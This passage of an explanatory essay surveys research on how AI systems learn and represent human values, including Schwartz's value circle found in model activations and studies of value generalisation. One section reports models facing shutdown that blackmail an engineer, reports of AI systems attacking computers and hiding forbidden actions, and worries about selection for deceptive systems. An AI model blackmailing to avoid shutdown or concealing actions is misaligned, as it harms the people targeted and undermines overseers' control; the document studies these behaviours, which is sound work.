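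If a model already has the concept, labels only have to show which concept is meant. A reviewer of the essay compares this to meeting someone who doesn't speak your language and points to one power outlet, then another. You would assume they meant power outlets, not "places that one should avoid touching with a screwdriver", though both descriptions fit.

Wentworth expects the labels to be an imperfect guide to people's values. His hope is that they will be good enough to point to the model's concept of values but too noisy for the model to learn exactly how people produced them. We can see how this might work with some invented numbers. Suppose a learner prefers the explanation of its labels that takes the fewest bits to write down, including any corrections. Selecting its existing concept of human values takes 10 bits, while describing the raters' habits in full takes 300. The raters depart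 from real values in 5% of the labels, and correcting for this takes about 0.29 bits per label on average. The full description of the raters needs no corrections. For N labels, the two explanations are equally long when

10 + 0.29N = 300

which gives N = 1,000. With fewer labels, the learner will use human values, and with more, it will model the raters. This assumes that the raters' mistakes are systematic. If they were completely random, a description of the raters couldn't predict them, and extra labels would do no harm.

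Wentworth admits that there may be no amount and quality of data that meets both conditions. Even if a model does represent human values simply, he gives this step only a 10–20% chance of working. He puts the chance for the whole path at about 10% (70% of 10–20% is 7–14%), and at perhaps half that in the long term. He worries most about deception, because developers will keep the systems that seem to do what they want and may therefore select for systems that are good at seeming to. The developers would then be in the same position as the raters. If the path did work, he thinks the machine would be pursuing a basically correct model of human values, and could help design its successors without compounding small errors in those values.

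### Shared concepts and different values

The same reviewer argues that "human values" can mean either the values an ideal philosopher would arrive at after very long reflection or whatever people mean when they use the phrase. The reviewer wouldn't recognise the philosopher's values even after seeing ten examples. A language model surely has the second concept, but people use the phrase in contradictory ways, and often to show off their own virtue. The reviewer would not want to live with a machine that maximised human values in the sense common in the average YouTube video.

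A model trained on human writing probably already has a concept of what people praise and approve of, which is a serious problem for the hope that raters will be hard to describe. If that concept took 12 bits to select instead of 300, and predicted the labels as well as the full description of the raters, it would become the shorter explanation after only seven labels.

Wentworth replied that he was fairly confident only about the inputs to human values, meaning the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people. He was much less sure that values themselves are natural abstractions, because they "vary a lot more across cultures" than the concept of a tree does. He said that nearly everyone he had talked to about the essay missed this distinction. It was easy to miss, because the essay gave the 70% as the chance of a simple representation of "human values". He later said that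 the figure referred to the inputs, and raised it to at least 85%. The essay's argument needs an estimate for values themselves, and this leaves no clear one.

Getting the inputs right would still be a big step, and Rane and colleagues want it done before anyone tries to teach a machine values. But two people can share the concepts of liberty and safety and still disagree about a curfew. Someone has to tell the machine how much weight to give each, and whose weights to use. Another reviewer points out that learning from unlabelled data can greatly reduce but not eliminate the need for labels, and that the machine's designers still need a correct account of how those labels relate to people's values.

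### Whether abstractions depend on the observer

A more basic objection is that learners share concepts because they resemble each other, not because the world favours those concepts. *Abstractions are not Natural* illustrates this with a game on a grid of 36 black or white pixels. One player gets points for making the top half black and the bottom half white. Another gets points for making the edge white and the middle black. If both have limited memory, the first will probably form the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and the second "edge" and "middle". A player with plenty of memory may not need such concepts, since it can store a rule for every pixel. The essay adds that a learner with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept "blue". It suggests that the hypothesis becomes almost trivial if we expect the same concepts only from learners with similar senses, surroundings,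 limits and goals.

Wentworth accepts that the learners need similar surroundings, but not the other conditions. People can't see infrared or radio waves, yet they developed both concepts as their abilities grew. He expects capable, general-purpose learners to use the same abstractions even if their goals differ, because reasoning without them takes vastly more computation or data. Weaker learners may use only some of them. He says his hypothesis isn't trivial, because evidence that capable learners with different goals use different abstractions would count against it. The pixel game doesn't refute it, because the game is too simple to require general abilities.

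Another commenter suggests putting both players on the same board, so that each has to learn the other's concepts to predict its moves. This need to predict is probably the best reason to expect language models to have human concepts, since they learn by predicting what people write. But people also write to impress, excuse themselves and mislead others, so a good predictor needs a concept of what people say they value as well as a concept of what they actually value. Both concepts may be natural, so the labels still have to distinguish the right one from the other.

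### Defining values through emotion research

These proposals would be easier to test if we knew what kind of thing a value is. Wentworth lists this as an unsolved problem, and thinks we might not recognise human values inside a model even if we were looking at them. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) offers a definition based partly on emotion research.

Economists often infer what people value from their choices, but choices don't always reflect what people value. In one experiment, children pointed to either a tray of five treats or a tray of two, knowing they would get the other one. Three-year-olds often pointed to the five treats and so got two. A machine inferring their preferences only from the treats they got would find that they preferred fewer. Sotala adds that wanting something and liking it depend on different processes in the brain, so people can crave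 things they don't enjoy.

His own definition comes from reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns from rewards. Such a machine estimates the value of each situation from the rewards likely to follow it:

value now = reward now + γ × value of the next situation

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. Sotala suggests that the brain does something similar and stores at least part of the result as feelings. On this view, human values are concepts that group together situations in which a person was rewarded, and that have come to feel good or bad in themselves. He uses appraisal theory to explain how very different situations can end up together. Losing a first love and losing a treasured possession have little in common physically, but both can make a person sad because the person judges that something valuable is gone.

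A machine using this definition would find out what rewards a particular person, map how they feel about each of their concepts, and use the map to rank possible outcomes and judge its own plans. It couldn't rewrite the person's brain to make them easier to please if that went against their present values. This would rule out Yudkowsky's permanent smiles if the map was accurate.

The definition relies mainly on whether something feels pleasant or unpleasant, which is the part of emotion that people and models seem to agree on best. But Sotala admits the definition isn't yet specific enough to make new predictions and doesn't fully explain why people act against their own higher aims. He concentrates on liking and largely sets wanting aside, a choice he describes as a conjecture.

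Sotala's example of a man who is afraid of snakes suggests a further problem. The man may turn down trips to the zoo, then become anxious about any occasion where somebody might invite him to one. Sotala uses this to show that feelings spread from one situation to those that lead to it, as values do in reinforcement learning. If meeting a snake had a value of −10 and the discount factor γ were 0.9, going to the zoo would have a value of −9 and the invitation −8.1. A machine that relied on these feelings might keep the man away from his friends, when he would much rather lose the fear. He may also feel bad about being so anxious, and the machine would then have to decide which feeling to act on. Sotala suggests that it could predict how the man would resolve the conflict after thinking it over, but notes that people may reach different conclusions depending on the order in which they consider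 their dilemmas.

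## Checking a model's concept of human values

A machine can misjudge what a person values if it is wrong about what the person thinks is possible. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Alice, who wants coffee. Her favourite bakery is in a closed courtyard, which she could reach by cutting through an unlocked building. She thinks the building is locked, so she goes to a fast-food place instead. A machine that assumes Alice knows the building is unlocked will infer that she prefers fast food.

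### Inferring values with the wrong concepts

The machine in this example uses inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from a person's actions to the rewards R that the person is pursuing. The standard version assumes that the person plans with a correct picture of what each action will do. Rane and colleagues let the person plan with a simplified picture T̃ instead, and have the machine infer both at once:

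P(R, T̃ | actions) ∝ P(actions | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃)

An example with invented numbers shows the difference this makes. Suppose the machine watches Alice on three mornings in different parts of town. On the first, the bakery is on the street, and she goes there. On the other two, it is in a courtyard, and she goes to the fast-food place. Assume she picks her favourite 90% of the time when she thinks she can reach both shops, and if she thinks she can reach only one, she goes to that one.

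| Alice prefers | She knows about the unlocked buildings | Probability of her three choices |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Yes | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 |
| Fast food | Yes | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 |
| Bakery | No | 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Fast food | No | 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1 |

The standard machine uses only the top two rows, so it assigns a 90% probability to Alice preferring fast food (0.081/0.090). A machine that starts with all four rows equally likely assigns an 83% probability to her preferring the bakery (0.909/1.09). It would still give the bakery the higher probability if it had started with only a 9% chance that she didn't know about the buildings. More data would not correct the standard machine, which would assign a 99% probability to the wrong answer after three more mornings with the same pattern.

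Rane and colleagues also give an upper limit on how much worse the machine could do by ignoring the person's picture of the world:

gap ≤ γ × (largest reward) / (1 − γ)² × (largest difference between T and T̃)

Here T is the true effect of each action, and γ is the discount on later rewards. The limit rises steeply as γ approaches 1, but it is too loose to be of much use in Alice's case. For a building that she thinks is locked but is really open, the difference between T and T̃ is 2, its maximum. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, the limit is 180. But every plan's total reward is between −10 and 10, so the gap can never exceed 20. The worked cases are therefore better evidence of the danger than the formula.

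The researchers tested both kinds of machine on simulated people walking through mazes. Each maze had a pink goal, a yellow goal and dark blue blocks, some with light blue notches that a walker could pass through. In the hardest case, the walker preferred pink but didn't realise that the notches were open, and so reached the pink goal in only one of three mazes. The standard machine inferred with high confidence that the walker preferred yellow, while the machine that inferred both preferences and beliefs correctly identified pink as the preferred goal.

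One hundred people then watched the same walks. In the three easier cases, 98–99% of them identified the preferred goal, and in the hardest case 70% did. Their answers correlated .970 with those of the machine that inferred both things and .757 with those of the standard machine, but each correlation rests on only four cases. The instructions had told people that walkers might not notice the notches and so might think a goal was out of reach. The experiment therefore shows that people can allow for someone else's mistaken beliefs when told that such mistakes are possible, but not that they do so unprompted.

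Alice's problem is also closer to not knowing a fact than to lacking a concept. The formula covers only misunderstandings about what actions will do. A machine could know exactly what Alice believed about every door and still mean something different by "fair" or "kind", and this analysis wouldn't detect the difference.

### Schwartz's circle

To compare concepts of whole values, researchers need a list of values and some idea of how they relate. Most use psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which defines basic values as goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and guide people's lives. His 1992 version has ten values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism (concern for all people and for nature).

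Schwartz arranges these in a circle. Neighbouring values have compatible motives, so someone who cares about achievement is likely to care about power too. Values on opposite sides conflict, as openness to change does with conservation (security, conformity and tradition), and concern for others does with the pursuit of one's own success. The evidence comes from questionnaires. *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025) reports that Schwartz's original study covered 9,140 students and teachers in 20 countries, and that a refined version with 19 values drew on 6,059 people in ten countries. The theory treats the circle as continuous, like a colour wheel, so the number of values depends on how one divides it.

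### The circle inside language models

*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2026) looked for this circle in open language models. The researchers took 26,334 questions related to values from real conversations with chatbots. The models answered them once without instructions and again with an instruction to prioritise a particular value, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether each answer expressed that value. For each value, the researchers subtracted the average activity over the answers that didn't express it from the average over those that did. This gave each value two directions, one for when the model expressed it spontaneously and one for when it had been told to. They then calculated the line the two directions had most in common.

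In Qwen2.5-7B, two principal components accounted for 72.5% of the variation among the ten shared lines. That figure is less striking given that two components would account for 22% even if the variation were spread evenly, since ten points can vary in at most nine dimensions. The arrangement of the lines is more relevant, and it resembled Schwartz's circle of values. His four broad groups fitted their predicted positions well (R² of about 0.6 to 0.7), and the ten separate values fitted better than chance. The differences between spontaneous and prompted expression did not form such a circle.

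The directions also affected behaviour. When Han and colleagues steered with them, the model's scores on Schwartz's questionnaire rose by about two points on a six-point scale. This worked in five languages, although the directions came from English. On a test of power-seeking and rule-breaking, steering towards power increased both, while steering towards benevolence reduced them. These results help because similarity comparisons can't detect whether a model's circle is reversed or rotated relative to Schwartz's.

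Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, made a more demanding comparison with 20 values spaced 18° apart. If two values are k steps apart, the predicted similarity of their directions is

cos(k × 18°)

This gives .95 for neighbouring values, 0 for values a quarter of the circle apart and −1 for opposites. The researchers compared these predictions with directions they had extracted from Qwen3.5-9B by several methods. Some methods average the difference in activity between answers that express a value and neutral answers. Directions from the best of these methods had a rank correlation of .51 with the predictions. Other methods adjust a direction until adding it makes the model choose the right answers. The resulting directions steered the model towards the target value about as well, but their correlations with the predictions were only .03 to .12, too small to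 distinguish from zero.

A direction can therefore make a model choose answers that favour tradition without having tradition's usual relations to other values. People who become more traditional usually also become more conformist and less keen on novelty. When Abootorabi and colleagues steered with the averaged directions, related values tended to rise and opposed ones to fall. When they used the directions adjusted for behaviour, the changes in other values hardly followed the circle. A tester who measured only the target value would have rated the two kinds of direction about equally.

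The circle was also weaker after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The best correlation fell from .51 to .33. Larger models of the same family had clearer circles, but a model's general ability did not reliably predict how clear its circle was. Gemma-4-31B, one of the strongest open models, scored .38, while the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B scored .41.

### How the labels help to draw the circle

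Both studies derived their directions from texts already sorted by Schwartz's categories, so neither found the values independently. One text can also express several neighbouring values. Suppose a researcher averages the model's activity over 200 texts for benevolence and 200 for universalism, and 60 texts are in both sets. In a space with thousands of dimensions, averages of unrelated texts are nearly perpendicular. But these two averages will have a cosine similarity of about 60/200, or .3, even if the model represents nothing about either value. If neighbours on the circle share more texts than opposites do, this overlap alone will reproduce part of the circle.

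Abootorabi and colleagues checked for this by favouring examples with a single value label. The correlations fell but remained statistically significant, so shared labels explain only part of the result. They also reworded every question and answer and found much the same pattern. Particular wordings are therefore an unlikely explanation, but vocabulary in general could still be one, since a paraphrase about tradition will still tend to mention ancestors or customs. Static word embeddings, which did well with emotion stories, would be a useful comparison.

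Abootorabi and colleagues found some support using a different theory of morality, Moral Foundations Theory. They extracted directions for its six concerns: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. The theory puts care and equality in one family and the other four in another. The averaged directions were more similar within families than between them, by .04 to .10. This test is easy to pass because it requires only that the two families differ.

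### Shared conflicts and different priorities

Even a perfect circle of values would show only which values compete, not which should take priority, and priority is what people most often argue about. Two people who accept the circle could still disagree about a curfew.

In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) asked 35 people living in 22 countries to sort 140 moral statements into nine columns, from lowest to highest priority. Each column had a fixed size, and the lowest and highest columns held only eight statements each, so nobody could call everything important. The answers fell into three broad viewpoints. Twenty-two people mainly emphasised empathy and protection, eight civic decency, and five liberty and accountability.

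Twelve language models then ranked the same statements, ten times at each of two settings for randomness. The researchers compared each model's average ranking with the three human viewpoints and kept the best match. The median correlation was only .143, and the highest was .332. Their two main measures compare how the statements are arranged relative to one another. These scores were also low, at best .372 and .176, but they are harder to interpret because the human arrangement came from differences between people, while each model's came from differences between its own repeated answers. Two models gave the same ranking every time, so the researchers couldn't calculate their arrangements.

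A model can give consistent answers that differ from people's. Gemini 2.5 Pro's repeated rankings correlated .997 at the less random setting, but its arrangement correlated −.03 with the human one. Zheng and colleagues also rephrased the instructions for GPT-5.1, and its average rankings under the two wordings correlated only .10 at the same setting. Some of this was ordinary inconsistency, since single runs with identical wording correlated .47. But the earlier formula for averaging ratings implies that averages of three such runs should correlate about .73, so most of the drop came from the wording.

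*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) made a much larger comparison and also found unusual priorities. It put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and placed the results in Schwartz's ten-value space, along with about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey. The models clustered tightly at the edge of the human range. Most were further from their closest country than the two most different countries were from each other. A shift in average values accounted for about 92% of this distance. The shift may reflect a real difference in priorities, but it could also arise if the scenarios given to the models weren't equivalent to the survey questions given to people.

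Both studies measured the models' own stated priorities, not their concept of human priorities. A historian can explain why a medieval knight put honour above safety without sharing that ranking. A tester could check the concept by giving a model some background about one of the 35 people and a few of that person's placements, then asking it to predict the rest.

### How far readers disagree about values in a text

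Most of these methods rely on a person or model to decide which values a text expresses. Epstein and colleagues measured how well people agree about this. They gave 1,079 Americans some training in what Schwartz's 19 values mean, then had them rate posts from the social network X for those values. One post said that not all disabilities are visible. Every rater thought it strongly expressed concern for all people and didn't express tradition, but they disagreed about whether it expressed humility.

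On average, two people's ratings of the same post had a rank correlation of .201. Epstein and colleagues call this measure very conservative, and it does understate how much people agreed. If two people each see a single, different value in a post, they agree that the other 17 are absent, yet their correlation is about −.05. If both see no values, they agree perfectly, but the calculation has to leave that pair out. On a scale from 0 to 6, a typical rating was 1.1 points from the average of the other raters' scores.

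GPT-4o's ratings correlated .165 with an individual's, slightly less than the .201 between two people. Training on 600 posts that people had mostly agreed about raised this to .294, and adding 25 calibration questions to learn how each person tends to read posts raised it to .334. If .201 is roughly the reliability of a single rater, even a perfect prediction of the average reader's ratings would correlate only about √.201, or .45, with one person's. The trained model therefore did much better than the raw correlations suggest.

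Some of the disagreement came from the readers' own values. For eight of the 19 values, how strongly readers held a value helped predict whether they saw it in a post. A model trained on such ratings may learn the readers' values as well as those the text expresses. Even a unanimous rating doesn't establish what the writer values, since someone may post about humility to make a good impression.

### Whether trained values carry over

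Developers increasingly describe the values they want in ordinary language and train the model on the description. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, for example, uses words like "virtue" and "wisdom" because Anthropic expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default. The model's grasp of those concepts therefore matters, but the model also has to act on them in situations its training didn't cover.

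Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic with older models in *Teaching Claude Why*. In one fictional test, a model is about to be shut down and learns that the person responsible is having an affair. Models that threatened to expose the affair often wrote beforehand that this could be considered blackmail. They evidently understood the concept well enough to recognise the case, so an exam about blackmail would not have revealed the problem.

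The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved in three such tests:

| Extra training | Misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which an AI behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also reasons about its ethics | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | About 1% |

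The advice data worked as well as the larger set of dilemmas with about one twenty-eighth as much text. It was also much less like the tests, since the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. The model trained on advice did best on a broader set of automated audits, whereas training on dilemmas like those in the tests did not reduce misconduct there. A developer who looked only at the table would have rated the two kinds of training as equal. The risk is like that of testing the wolf detector on more photographs with snow, except that here the training itself was fitted to the test.

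Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. This cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though none of the material targeted blackmail. Models that remembered the constitution better also tended to behave better, which suggests that they weren't just reciting it. But the models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, and this gap persisted in the later Claude Opus 4.5. A model can therefore describe the intended values accurately without giving them as its own.

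Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) gave a less encouraging account in *Interpretability team priorities update*, from Anthropic's interpretability team. Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update also mentions that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. This account is compatible with that of Kutasov and colleagues, who found that some training carried over and some didn't. They couldn't fully explain the difference, so promising datasets still need to be tested on situations very different from their own examples.

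Such testing is getting harder. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If a model could have worked out what to do without writing out its reasoning, an admirable written argument is weaker evidence of what led to its action.

### How far the emotion case applies

Several lessons from emotion research apply directly to values. Researchers dispute the categories of both, so a test built on Schwartz's list could miss a value that he doesn't separate from similar ones. Labels for values, like labels for faces, record appearances. A model could also learn a different concept that is at least as prominent in human writing, such as what people praise or what their political side approves of. Just as tests can separate a smile from happiness, a tester could separate these concepts from values by using cases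 where people praise a sacrifice they would never make, or where somebody quietly gives up a great deal for a cause that most readers dislike.

Values are harder to check in one respect because people revise them on reflection. People can settle what they mean by "fear", but even if nearly everyone in a society approves of a punishment, they may later decide they were wrong. The tester therefore can't treat today's majority answer as final. One partial solution is to ask people the same question before and after they learn relevant facts and hear opposing arguments, then check whether the model can predict their second answers. This would also help separate changed values from corrected beliefs, since Alice would switch to the bakery as soon as someone told her about the door.

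Values also have no bodily measure. Barrett and colleagues found no bodily measure that reliably separates one emotion from another, but an experimenter can at least show someone a snake and record a racing heart within seconds. A commitment to fairness may last for decades without producing any particular sensation. The tester has to rely on what people say and choose, which also depends on people's beliefs and who is watching.

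The largest difference appears when a machine acts on the concept. An emotion detector in a shop classifies whoever walks in, so its error rate on typical customers is a reasonable guide to its performance there. Error rates are a poor guide for a machine that searches through many plans, like the one whose 99.9% accurate happiness detector usually led it to a bad plan.

How much an imperfect match with human judgment matters depends on the kind of error. Suppose a machine's scores for plans correlate .95 with how highly people would rate them on reflection, and both follow a bell curve. The best-scoring of a million plans will be about 4.9 standard deviations above average on the machine's scale and can be expected to be about 4.6 above on the human scale, so it will be an excellent choice. Now suppose that one plan in 100,000 is mediocre but gets a machine score ten standard deviations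 above average. The correlation is still about .95, but about ten of the million plans will be like this, and the machine will choose one of them. A tester who checked 10,000 plans at random would have about a 90% chance of finding none of these.
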